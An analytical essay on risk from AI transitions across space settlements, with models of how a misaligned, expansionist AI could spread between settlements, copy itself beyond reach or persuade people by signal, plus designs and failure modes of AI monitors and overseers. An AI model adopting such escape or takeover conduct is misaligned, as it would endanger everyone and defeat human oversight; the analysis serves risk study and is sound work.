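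The chance of a new attempt may rise again as technology improves. At first, perhaps only a government would have enough chips and power to build an advanced AI, but later a university or a wealthy family might too. If ten groups in each settlement could build one, and each was as likely to try as the government was, the risk with a hundred settlements would rise from 1 per cent per century to nearly 10 per cent. Better defences could more than offset this increase. If the existing AIs stopped all but one in a thousand of the disasters, these groups would take about ten thousand years to add as much risk as that first transition.

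## Whether one settlement's failure can be contained

Most of the totals so far assume that a failed AI transition in one settlement destroys all the others. In the comparison with copied AIs, the risk for ten separate AIs fell from 9.6 to about 1 per cent when s, the chance that a failure spreads, was lowered from 100 to 10 per cent. This is because each settlement then contributes a risk of q × s instead of q.

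The table covers only AI transitions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. If everyone lived on Earth, the risk of extinction would also be 1 per cent, because a failure that never left Earth would still kill everyone.

| Chance that a failure spreads (s) | Earth alone | 2 settlements | 10 settlements | 100 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
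| 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

For two settlements, the chance of losing everyone is

2qs + q²(1 − 2s),

which is less than q exactly when s is below one half. If AI were the only danger, a second settlement would make humanity safer whenever a failure was more likely to stay local than to spread. A group of n settlements is safer than Earth alone if s is below roughly 1/n. The weakest-link argument therefore needs a high s to count against the first colony, but against a thousand colonies it needs only about one failure in a thousand to spread.

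### Attack and defence between settlements

Stone estimated in 2025 that a superintelligence would have an 80 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation. This is close to an estimate of s, although he was imagining an AI that already had more than a star system's resources. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he accepted that wars have usually favoured the defender, but he expected destruction to win in the end because countries took thousands of years to create and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He was especially worried about an AI that did not care about its own survival and could set off vacuum decay.

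The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Missiles can destroy cities because cities don't move, but the same countries also have missile submarines, which are hard to destroy because nobody knows where they are. Vacuum decay would be useless to an expansionist AI because it would destroy the resources the AI wanted. It is a reason to fear a different kind of misaligned AI, one that wants to destroy everything.

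Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote a study of how AI could fix institutions in place for very long periods, replied under Stone's post that defence would probably win. He argued that destroying something very far away requires concentrating a lot of energy on a small area, for example with a narrow laser beam or a well-aimed rock, and that the target can defeat this by moving unpredictably. He also thought that Stross's griefers would mainly threaten societies without advanced technology, because an advanced society could watch for self-replicating machines and destroy their weapons early. He put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 per cent, but said he was not very confident because he was relying on a single argument.

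Dodging works better the farther away the attacker is. An attacker sees where the target was when the light left it, and a laser beam then takes as long to travel back. Suppose a space habitat changes its speed at random by one metre per second. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, the round trip for light takes 25 minutes, and the habitat ends up about 1.5 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. If the attacker is at the nearest star, the round trip takes 8.5 years, and the habitat ends up about 270,000 kilometres from its expected position, which is most of the distance from Earth to the Moon. A beam wide enough to cover everywhere the habitat might be would be too weak to do much harm. A city on Mars cannot dodge, and an attacker could predict its position centuries ahead.

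The most detailed case for defence concerns a much larger conflict, a war between two neighbouring galaxies that each have fully developed technology. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this case, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarised it in 2026. In his analysis, Millidge argues that lasers would arrive without warning but could hit only predictable targets. Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but the defender could see them coming and would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would make them visible for thousands of years. A defender spread over billions of habitats on random orbits would be almost impossible to wipe out, and an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would do better to stay in its own galaxy.

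Much of this advantage disappears over shorter distances. Light from the launch of a projectile arrives before the projectile does, so the most warning a defender can get is

D × (1/v − 1),

where D is the distance in light years, v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and the answer is in years. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, that is more than 250,000 years between the two galaxies, less than six months from the nearest star, and under a minute and a half between Earth and Mars. Slower weapons would give more warning, but an AI on Earth would still need only months to send ordinary rockets to Mars. Wiblin stresses that the defender has to be mature, dispersed and prepared, and says that humanity will remain extremely vulnerable while it is clustered around a few predictable objects such as Earth and Mars. The first settlements to build advanced AI would probably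 be in exactly that position.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique of Millidge's analysis, accepts its conclusion but disputes several of the steps. It argues that laser beams would spread too much between galaxies to work as Millidge supposed. The radius of the spot is about 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D here the width of the mirror. Lasers could still threaten a planet from a nearby star, because an infrared laser with a mirror ten kilometres wide could keep its beam narrower than Earth over the distance to us from the nearest star. The critique's more important objection is that Millidge assumed two equally strong sides, when strength is normally unequal.

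By February 2026, Stone also leaned towards defence, but he could not say how large its advantage was, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker needs a thousand times the defender's resources to win. An AI that starts equal to its neighbour and keeps doubling its industry will have that much after ten doublings if the neighbour does not grow. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that expanded into the rest of the solar system would have room for about thirty doublings. Stone's exception for self-replicating machines that have time to grow in empty space could therefore cover most of the cases that matter.

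Specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit today. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, logistics and tracking all help the attacker there. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this belief a misperception that drives countries into self-defeating policies. Satellites are not much like distant settlements, but disagreement about existing weapons and targets is a reason not to be very sure how wars between superintelligent machines would go.

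Finnveden's figure also differs from s because it reflects uncertainty about how space warfare works everywhere, so it can't be applied separately to each failure. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that attackers always win and a 60 per cent chance that they never do. With q at 1 per cent, ten settlements then have a total risk of 3.8 per cent, almost the same as if each failure had its own 40 per cent chance of spreading. For a thousand settlements, the total is 40 per cent instead of 98 per cent. Shared uncertainty about alignment limits the total risk in the same way.

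The value of s would probably be close to 100 per cent for small towns on Mars facing an AI that controlled Earth, but it could be very low for well-defended settlements many light years apart. A single figure for all settlements leaves out most of what the two sides disagree about.

### Spread by signal

An AI might also spread by transmitting a copy of itself, or instructions for building one. The message would travel at the speed of light and take almost no resources to send, and a settlement could not dodge it. But it would need a recipient, so in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall hoped that some settlements would not listen. He thought that if there were ten settlements in the solar system, there was a reasonable chance that at least some would break off communication and find effective ways to enforce the ban.

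Rendall admitted that enforcement would be imperfect. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tempting people to listen. He suggested that isolated settlements could use their own superintelligences to block outside signals, or that some might give up modern technology altogether.

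Both suggestions have drawbacks. A settlement that builds a superintelligence to guard its borders goes through its own AI transition without outside help. Giving up technology would be fatal in most places people might settle. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* doubted that people could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. A lunar town that shut down its machines would run out of air, so a low-technology refuge would need a world with breathable air.

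Another commenter raised the threat of automated killer probes, which need no receiver and are much easier to send a long way than a human colony, but thought few misaligned AIs would hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. Rendall agreed about the motives and added that settlements able to detect a probe might have the advantage in fighting it off, though settlements that had returned to pre-modern life would not.

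The commenter replied by citing the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. If an AI had a reason to kill them, such as turning all available matter into computers, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto, which a present-day spacecraft can reach in about ten years. This is the better argument when the AI is expansionist, because it has a use for the settlement's resources whether or not it cares about the settlers. An AI that did not seek to expand beyond one planet would leave an isolated group on another alone, but the weakest-link argument is not about that kind of AI.

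Isolation can still reduce the risk if the AI has trouble sending ships. Suppose each of ten settlements independently has a 10 per cent chance of cutting itself off completely. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. Now suppose three do, and ships have a 30 per cent chance of overrunning each of them. If the outcomes of the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 2.7 per cent. But a ship design that defeats one isolated settlement would probably defeat the others, which would bring that chance close to 30 per cent.

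A settlement also has to stop listening before another settlement fails, because if it waits for news of the disaster, it will still be listening when the AI starts transmitting. The drawback of stopping early is that it will miss any warning that armed ships are on their way.

### A model of contagion

The cases so far cover only failures that stay local or destroy everyone, but a failure might destroy some settlements and not others. The following example uses mathematics from models of infectious disease to make a simple estimate of how far a failure would spread.

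Suppose that each fallen settlement tries once to overrun each of the others and succeeds with probability c. With n settlements, the first to fall directly overruns an average of R = c(n − 1) others. If R is below 1, each fallen settlement overruns fewer than one other on average, and the spread usually dies out. If R is 0.5, for example, about two settlements fall on average, including the first.

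If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out early by luck, but it may also become very large. When there are many settlements, the share z that fall in a large outbreak is the solution above zero of

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

In this model, z is also the chance that a single failure starts a large outbreak. At R = 2, both are about 80 per cent. With a hundred settlements, the approximate results are:

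| R | c | Chance of a large outbreak | Settlements lost in one | Chance that all 100 fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Negligible | None occurs | Negligible |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 80 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 94% | 94 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 99% | 99 | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | More than 99.9% | All | More than 99% |

Losing everyone takes a much more dangerous AI than losing most people does. A large outbreak becomes possible once R exceeds 1, but the chance that nobody escapes stays small until R approaches the natural logarithm of the number of settlements, which is about 4.6 for a hundred.

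The effect of adding settlements depends on whether c changes. Suppose c stays at 20 per cent regardless of the number of settlements. After one failure, the chance that all the settlements fall is 20 per cent with two settlements, 8 per cent with five, 22 per cent with ten, about 75 per cent with twenty and 99.9 per cent with fifty. The chance falls at first because the AI has to win more times, then rises because each surviving settlement faces more attackers. In a crowded solar system, where each new settlement is within reach of all the old ones, s could rise with n, making the risk higher than the simple formula gives.

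If new settlements are further away, the average c should fall as n grows. Suppose it falls just fast enough to keep R at 2. With a hundred settlements and q at 1 per cent for each, there is a 55 per cent chance of at least one large outbreak. There is almost no chance that such an outbreak would take every settlement, and about twenty would survive. Humanity would not be extinct, but the loss could still be an existential catastrophe if the AI kept the other eighty for good and the survivors could never expand again.

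The model overstates the survivors' chances in one respect, because it allows each fallen settlement only one attempt on each target. If all eighty fallen settlements tried again with the same 2 per cent chance, only about four of the twenty survivors would remain, and a third round would more likely than not leave none. The survivors would last only if the AI gave up or they used the time between attacks to improve their defences.

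It is too pessimistic in another respect, because it gives every settlement the same chance of falling, whereas a real group might include a few that were unusually remote or well armed. If one settlement could withstand any attacker, the chance of losing everyone would fall to the chance that this settlement's own AI failed.

### Defence by settlements with aligned AI

Other settlements may already have trustworthy AI when a failure happens. Suppose that a failure in the first settlement to go through its AI transition always spreads, but that once one settlement has succeeded, later failures have only a 10 per cent chance of spreading. With ten settlements and q at 1 per cent, the total risk is

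1 − 0.99 × 0.999^9,

or about 1.9 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if the first success gave no protection. The first transition accounts for just over half of the 1.9 per cent, and Earth would face that part of the risk even if nobody left.

This protection depends on how long the head start is. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that growth will keep accelerating after advanced AI, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. If an AI-run economy doubled every six months, a two-year lead would make the first settlement sixteen times as strong as the second when the second began, while a one-month lead would give it an advantage of only about 12 per cent. A misaligned AI that came first would gain just as much from its lead, and later settlements would then have to build their own AIs under attack.

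A settlement with a friendly AI may not use it to contain a hostile one. The post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that friendly AI may never expand into space. Companies, police forces, armies or governments would control it, and the people in charge might oppose expansion or lack the authority to order it. A hostile AI would have no such limits. If the defenders stayed on their planet while the attacker kept doubling, even a lead of sixteen to one would be gone after four doublings. Defence therefore seems to require the friendly AI to do much of the expanding, or at least to stop a hostile one from claiming the empty space between settlements.

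Stone's later view of space warfare removes much of his earlier reason for doubting that an aligned superintelligence could protect others. The doubt still applies if the attacker has grown unnoticed or has found a weapon that nobody can stop. Organised monitoring is meant to deal with both cases.

Distance limits how much one settlement can help another. Rescue ships have to cross the same space as the attacker's ships, and if they arrive after the attacker has dug in, they face the same disadvantages it did. Radio could deliver warnings and designs for defences faster, but the recipients would have to trust the sender. A misaligned AI could send a convincing offer of help, and a settlement that had stopped listening to keep such an AI out would miss a genuine offer.

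A strong advantage for defenders would also protect the settlement that had failed. In an August 2025 comment on Stone's post, Aviel Parrack wrote that he had once found the idea of a defence-dominant universe reassuring, but had come to worry that a civilisation doing terrible things would be unassailable in one. The same would be true of a misaligned AI that had taken over a distant star system. Its neighbours might stop it from spreading but be unable to remove it, so they would have to guard against it for as long as it lasted.

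Containment might have to last a very long time, and the balance between attack and defence could change. Forethought notes that past periods of strong defence ended when new weapons overcame castles and trenches. If attackers had a 1 per cent chance per century of gaining the advantage, a contained AI would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such opening within ten thousand years. Forethought also suggests that the advantage could become permanent once all the important technologies had been discovered. The neighbours would then be safe if they were still ahead at that point.

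## Common rules and monitoring across settlements

Stopping people from building a hostile AI is easier than containing one afterwards, so settlements that could not rely on their defences would want common rules for developing AI. But each settlement would also have reasons to evade the rules, because it could save money by being less careful than its neighbours and might fall behind if it was more careful.

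### Who pays for caution

Suppose ten equally large settlements each spend money on making their own AI transitions safer, and a failure in any one of them would kill everyone. Each settlement pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only a tenth of the benefit. If halving the risk always costs the same amount, each settlement acting alone will accept about ten times the risk that all ten would choose together. For example, if they would jointly choose a risk of 0.1 per cent per settlement, they would separately choose about 1 per cent, which raises the total risk from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

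A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they help pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) studied cases where the supply equals the smallest contribution, and called this the weakest-link rule. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along part of the shore. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island.

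Nobody on Anarchia gains by building a dyke higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dykes. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that each member of such a group will match the others up to the level that suits its own costs and benefits. If three residents would prefer dykes of five, four and two metres, all three will build to two metres at most. They may get stuck at a lower height, because nobody gains by raising one dyke alone. Adding residents with different costs makes the island less safe, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds building very expensive. But any number of identical residents can reach the best height without a central authority.

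Hirshleifer expected people to neglect weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, because a resident who skips work on the dyke loses its protection too and so gains little by relying on others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as predicted.

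This is more hopeful than the example of ten settlements because precautions combine differently there. Hirshleifer's rule fits a shared defence, such as a computer network that an AI can enter wherever protection is weakest. It fits the risk of starting a disaster less well, because a settlement that makes its own AI safer reduces the total risk even if its neighbours do nothing. If one neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of destroying everyone, caution elsewhere is still worth about 70 per cent of what it would be if that neighbour were perfectly safe. Settlements therefore have less reason than the islanders to copy the most careless member, but more to gain by leaving precautions to others.

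Economists use the term "weaker-link" for goods where the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that countries can do better than acting separately by designing self-enforcing arrangements for such goods. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that even the best outcome under the weakest-link rule is inefficient when participants know only their own costs. Settlements that hid what safety cost them would have trouble agreeing on how much each should do.

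Rich settlements can gain by paying to make a careless settlement more careful. In the earlier group of ten settlements with one careless member, making that member as careful as the rest lowered the total risk by 26 percentage points. A careful settlement that made its own AI perfectly safe would lower the total risk by only about 0.6 points. A rich settlement would therefore benefit from helping even if it spent a quarter of the value it placed on its own survival.

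Brooks shows how two parties might divide such a cost. Two people each own half of a square island, and the first wants much more protection than the second. A dyke around the first owner's half would be as long as three sides of the square, while a dyke around the whole island would be as long as four. The first owner could therefore pay a little under three quarters of the cost of a shared dyke and be no worse off than with a private one. The second owner would pay the rest and could be better off too.

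Brooks meant the private wall as an objection to Hirshleifer, because someone who can build one doesn't depend on the lowest dyke. Likewise, a settlement able to keep out any hostile AI would have no selfish reason to help its neighbours. The less certain its defences are, the more it should be willing to pay to help its neighbours.

Two problems remain. If one donor is enough, every rich settlement would prefer another to be that donor. This resembles what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts and people undersupply the good most severely. Payments might also reward recklessness, since a settlement could exaggerate its dangers to get more money. Donors could reduce this temptation by sending safety researchers and tested software instead of cash.

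Varian suggests setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls below it pay for the damage if the system fails. The standard also gives everyone a common level to aim for, which helps keep a group from getting stuck at a lower one. But no court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone. Settlements would have to punish carelessness before it did harm, so they would need inspectors.

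### Races and first strikes

Fear of a rival can lead a settlement to take more risk than the desire to save money would. Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that everyone has an individual incentive to help create advanced AI, even if this brings an enormous collective risk.

An example shows how this could lead to a race. Two settlements are building advanced AI, and whichever finishes first will stop the other. A careful project has a 1 per cent chance of destroying both settlements, and a hasty one has a 10 per cent chance. If only one settlement hurries, it finishes first. Otherwise, each has an even chance of finishing first.

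A settlement gains no safety by being careful if its rival hurries, because the rival's project will finish first and expose both to the 10 per cent risk. If the rival is careful, the settlement gains by hurrying when coming second would reduce the value of its future by more than about 18 per cent. Both will then hurry, even though both would be better off if neither did.

If the loss from coming second is below 18 per cent, each settlement will be careful as long as it expects the other to be. Inspectors who could prove that both were keeping to the agreement might then be enough to prevent a race. Above 18 per cent, the settlements would also need penalties or a way to make losing less harmful. For example, they could agree that the winner would share its AI and not use it to rule the loser.

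A frightened settlement might also attack. Remmelt (2023), in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, presents an essay by Forrest Landry, who thinks war between Earth and a Martian colony would be inevitable. Slow communication would make the two planets' cultures and technologies drift apart until neither could keep track of the weapons the other might have. Each could destroy the other without warning, so one would "for sure" strike first. Landry expects this to take up to about a thousand years.

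A commenter called Larks replied that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, but Australians showed no sign of wanting to attack Britain. Larks added that people on Mars could watch the same news as people on Earth, visit Earth to study, and receive weapons inspectors. Landry answered that technology now makes cultures change much faster, and that the old empires had no weapons that could completely destroy the other side.

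Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, doubted that any of Landry's four steps (different cultures, different technologies, untraceable weapons and an advantage in striking first) had to follow from the one before. One authority might govern both planets, both might reach the limits of technology before Mars could support itself, or one might be advanced enough to watch the other. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following, the chance of all four happening would be 41 per cent. A third commenter, JWS, argued that nobody can predict social change over centuries with the certainty Landry claims.

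The last step is also doubtful on military grounds. A reply to the LessWrong copy of *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* argues that a planet would see a fleet of weapons coming, so striking first would bring no advantage with present technology, though projectiles travelling close to the speed of light might be unstoppable. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues that asteroid bombardment also favours the defender, because aiming an asteroid at a planet is harder than deflecting it. If there were several settlements, the others could punish an attacker.

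Landry's conclusion is much too certain, but the AI transition could create a more immediate reason to attack. A settlement might believe that its neighbour was months away from an AI that would give the neighbour a permanent advantage. The settlement could prevent this by destroying the neighbour's data centres rather than its whole planet, but it would lose the chance if it waited. Inspections could also help here, by showing that the project was less advanced than the settlement feared or that the neighbour was willing to share.

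### Why enforcement has to be local

According to NASA, radio messages take 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes. Vera (2025) writes in *From Space to Street* that periodic blackouts of up to two weeks will also interrupt communication. An authority on Earth could read reports from Mars and send orders on most days. But an AI could copy itself to other computers before a warning arrived, and people planning a forbidden experiment could wait for a blackout.

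Sending help would take far longer. Ordinary rockets need eight or nine months to reach Mars, and suitable launch dates come about 26 months apart, so inspectors or soldiers from Earth might not arrive for almost three years. The ten-thousand-chip training run described earlier would finish in 290 days.

Earth would learn of trouble at the nearest star 4.25 years after it began, and an order to stop would take another 4.25 years to get there. During those eight and a half years, an AI-run economy that doubled every six months would grow about 130,000-fold. If a settlement is D light years away and ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, outside enforcers can arrive no sooner than

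D × (1 + 1/v)

years after the first visible sign of trouble. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, that is about 47 years for the nearest star.

A distant authority could write the rules, compare reports and send advice, but whoever stops a dangerous project must already be at the settlement. Landry argues more abstractly that signals limited by the speed of light can never fully control fast events on another planet. This is a good reason not to rely on an emergency switch on Earth, but a weak reason to expect war, because peaceful neighbours do not need full control over each other.

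### Proposals for rules and monitors

In the discussion under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Ord wanted a constitution for all settlements. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers, and Finnveden agreed. Another commenter, Jacob Watts, preferred a network of monitors with little power of their own. In the post itself, Stone had called for a much stronger system of government.

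| Proposal | What someone would watch | Who would act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constitution | Attacks, advanced weapons and seizures of territory | Ord does not specify | Depends on who enforces it |
| AI monitors sent with settlers | Anything the law forbids | The monitors | At once, if they have the means |
| Stone's governing system | Every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to astronomical suffering | The system itself, with local overseers | Before the disaster starts |
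| Watts's limited monitors | Signs of a few forbidden activities | Whoever receives the alert | Quickly if they are local, otherwise after months or decades |

Ord had long thought that humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution that banned hostile acts, preparing advanced weapons for them, and improper attempts to take new territory. Such rules might calm the fears that lead to races and first strikes, but they would not prevent the accidents that worried Ord. A misaligned AI is an accident from its makers' point of view, so a constitution would have to regulate how people build AI as well as how they use it.

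Shlegeris thought people would "just sort out some strategy for enforcing laws", such as the monitors. These would travel with the settlers and enforce the rules there, so signal delay would hardly matter. Finnveden expected interstellar settlement to be slow and difficult enough for very capable AIs to find good solutions first, provided people had solved alignment. That condition matters because trustworthy monitors can exist only after at least one successful AI transition, so they could protect people from later failures but not from the first. Stone hoped Finnveden was right, but feared that AI might speed up technology more than it improved people's judgement.

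Local monitors would have an easy job at first. By counting imported chips and metering the power station, they would detect a 290-day training run on ten thousand chips months before it ended. If better methods made training a hundred times as efficient, someone could do the same work in the same time with a hundred chips and 140 kilowatts. Monitoring would have to intrude further into people's lives as training needed fewer chips and less power, because monitors would have to look inside ordinary computers and perhaps at what researchers were writing.

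Stone set out six requirements for a system that could prevent every danger to a galactic civilisation:

1. It spreads ahead of human settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. It can observe any activity connected with those routes.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from following them.
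6. It can detect emerging alien civilisations and either join with them or cooperate with them.

Stone said the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God", and thought people might need to build at least a superintelligence before leaving for other stars. He expected that watching a whole galaxy would take many superintelligences that acted independently but coordinated, because of signal delay.

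These requirements are stricter than necessary for the AI problem, at least among a few settlements around one sun. The overseers would need to be in place before each settlement's AI transition, recognise dangerous AI projects, and be able to stop them. They would not need to govern aliens or foresee every discovery in physics. Stone wanted certainty because he was considering a whole galaxy, but overseers of a few settlements could miss some dangerous projects and still be useful.

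Watts thought that creating something like God was a bad solution. He imagined machines that looked only for particular dangers, instantly deleted everything else they saw, and alerted others instead of using force. People could then design the enforcement separately and make it fairer. Stone liked how this would protect liberty, but asked whether somebody could trigger a disaster before the alert went out and help arrived. Stone thought it would work if star systems could communicate almost instantly.

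The objection is strong for vacuum decay, which nobody can undo, but weaker for AI, because training takes time and local police could respond to an alert within minutes. Watts accepted that monitoring might have to be intense and local. He suggested that local law enforcement could run a single-purpose monitoring system, and that neighbours might threaten to invade any place that could not prove it had one. He also thought that a world of poor farmers would need much less monitoring than the head of a company doing automated research.

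That threat brings back the danger of war. If a monitor breaks down or a message goes missing, a neighbour might mistake the silence for cheating. A rule that allowed time for repairs and a visit before any attack would be safer but would also give cheaters more time.

### What the Outer Space Treaty already provides

Governments already have some duties to watch one another in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains early versions of several of these proposals, though its drafters were thinking of spacecraft and weapons.

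| Article | What it requires or allows | Weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| VI | Governments must authorise and continually supervise private activity in space | A self-governing settlement may have no government on Earth to supervise it |
| IX | Governments must consult others before activities that could cause harmful interference | The others have no veto |
| XI | Governments agree to report what they do in space, as far as is feasible | Each government judges what is feasible |
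| XII | Stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies must admit visitors from other member states, on a basis of reciprocity | Visitors must give notice, and stations in open space are exempt |
| XVI | Any member may withdraw with a year's notice | A settlement could leave before inspectors reached it |

Article VI is the most useful of these in the near future. If a company trained an advanced AI at a lunar base, its home government would already have a legal duty to supervise the work. Article VIII also gives governments jurisdiction over the spacecraft on their registers and the people in them. These rules work much better for an outpost that still depends on Earth than for an independent settlement. Only states can join the treaty, and Article II forbids national claims to territory in space, so it is unclear how the treaty would apply to a Martian town that declared independence.

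Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives visitors access to stations, installations, equipment and vehicles, but it doesn't mention software or records. Visitors must give reasonable notice, which is sensible where a surprise visit could endanger the air supply, but it also gives people time to delete files or send a trained model elsewhere by radio. An agreement about AI would need inspectors who lived in the settlement and meters that kept recording between inspections.

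No treaty binds a settlement that refuses to join. Suppose 95 of 100 settlements accept monitors that make their AI transitions perfectly safe. If each of the five outsiders has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying everyone, the total risk is 0.5 per cent. But the settlements that stay out may be the ones that want to take risks. If each outsider has a 2 per cent chance of destroying everyone, the total risk is 9.6 per cent, about the same as if all 100 settlements had no monitors and a 0.1 per cent chance each.

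### When the overseer is the danger

An overseer strong enough to stop any settlement could also rule them all. If it was misaligned, or if the wrong people gained control of it, every settlement would be affected from the start. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

This danger can be compared with the one the overseer removes. Let f be the fraction of each settlement's risk that it removes, and u the chance that it ruins everything itself. If failures always spread and the risks are independent, the overseer makes humanity safer when

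u < 1 − [(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − f)q)]^n.

With q at 0.1 per cent and f at 95 per cent, the limits are:

| Settlements | Risk without an overseer | Risk left in the settlements with one | Overseer is worth having if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.9% | 61% |

Even a fairly dangerous overseer could be better than none if there are a hundred settlements, but with only two it would have to be almost as trustworthy as the settlements. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in the first overseer built. The limit on how dangerous the overseer can be also depends on s, the chance that a failure spreads. If only one failure in ten spreads, the limit for a hundred settlements falls to about 1 per cent.

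Making the overseer more thorough gains little. An overseer that stopped every failure in a hundred settlements would be worth having if u, the chance of tyranny, was below 9.5 per cent. For one that stopped 95 per cent of failures, the threshold is only about half a percentage point lower. Giving the overseer the power to catch the last few failures is therefore a mistake if that power raises the chance of tyranny by more than half a point. This counts against Stone's requirement that nobody should be able to avoid the system, at least for a civilisation of this size.

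The chance u has to cover the overseer's whole time in power. If the overseer had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of turning into a tyrant, that alone would bring u to 9 per cent in about 9,500 years. An overseer that guards only against first AI transitions should therefore give up its powers once they are over. If people keep building new AIs from scratch, the risk the overseer prevents also returns every century, so the case for keeping the overseer is stronger.

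In his vulnerable world paper, Bostrom argued that much stronger policing and global governance could stabilise such a world. Nielsen, in his notes on the paper, expressed the usual fear of surveillance by describing the result as a world saved from destruction in which "you now live under Big Brother". He nevertheless wondered whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty and privacy as well as prevent catastrophes. He saw plenty of room for improvement because most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition.

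He was also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seemed to have done with all they know about people. This is weak evidence about how an overseer of all the settlements would behave, because companies have to obey courts and can lose their customers. The overseer might be stronger than any court, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

Dividing the power to act among several monitors could help. Suppose a settlement has three monitors of independent designs, each with a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, and two must agree before either can act. The chance that at least two go wrong is about 0.7 per cent. The same rule makes a dangerous project harder to hide. If each monitor independently misses 5 per cent of such projects, at least two will miss the same one only about 0.7 per cent of the time. Shared flaws would weaken both protections, as they do when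 settlements copy one AI.

Limiting what the monitors can do would help too. A monitor that can only cut the power to a data centre is much less dangerous than one that commands an army. But cutting the power would not stop an AI that had already escaped to other computers, so the monitor would have to act early and would sometimes shut down harmless work.

Parrack, who had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, came to think it might be necessary. In his comment on Stone's post, he imagined "servant angels", enforcers with great power but few privileges and tight limits on what they could do. Some might be simple automatic systems and others highly intelligent, but people would need to be able to verify that they were safe. He wanted people to hand over power gradually, in exchange for such assurances, and to be able to amend the arrangement. He preferred this to building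 a benevolent god and hoping for the best, because people could not take back power if the god refused to return it.

Parrack's proposal does not avoid the original difficulty, because verifying that a very intelligent enforcer is safe is an alignment problem. Its main advantage is that people could find mistakes while the enforcers were still weak. In Stone's design, by contrast, nobody could correct the system because nobody could overthrow it. He raised the option of a "back door" that would allow a galaxy-wide disaster if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. A back door would add to u, since someone might open it by mistake or on purpose.

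A powerful overseer is hardest to justify when there are only a few settlements, but that is also when settlers still depend on Earth and are most likely to accept one. By the time there are a hundred settlements, many may be strong enough to refuse. One compromise would be for every new settlement's founding charter to require resident inspectors and chip meters, and to require further agreement from the settlers before the monitors get more power.

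## Limiting the number or power of settlements

Fewer or weaker settlements would leave an overseer with less to do. In his 2026 post, Stone traced the danger to actors in space being powerful, divergent and abundant. He wanted to remove at least one of these three conditions while still letting people put most of the universe's resources to good use, live good lives and choose their own goals.

Stone thought divergence was probably the easiest condition to remove, for example by giving every star system the same AI. He also considered sending civilisations apart so fast that the expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of one another's reach, but moving whole star systems would use resources that people could have spent on living well. People could instead limit abundance and power by delaying settlement, capping the number of settlements or what each one owns, or founding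 only settlements that cannot build dangerous AI.

| Limit | Condition it removes | Does it work against AI? | Who could stop one defector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Abundance, for a while | Yes, if it lasts until Earth has trustworthy AI | Governments on Earth |
| Cap on the number | Abundance | Yes, if it counts governments | The existing settlements |
| Cap on resources | Power | Poorly, because AI may need little energy | An enforcer richer than any settlement |
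| Harmless settlements only | Power, or the actors themselves | Yes, if they stay harmless | Inspectors, before the ship leaves |

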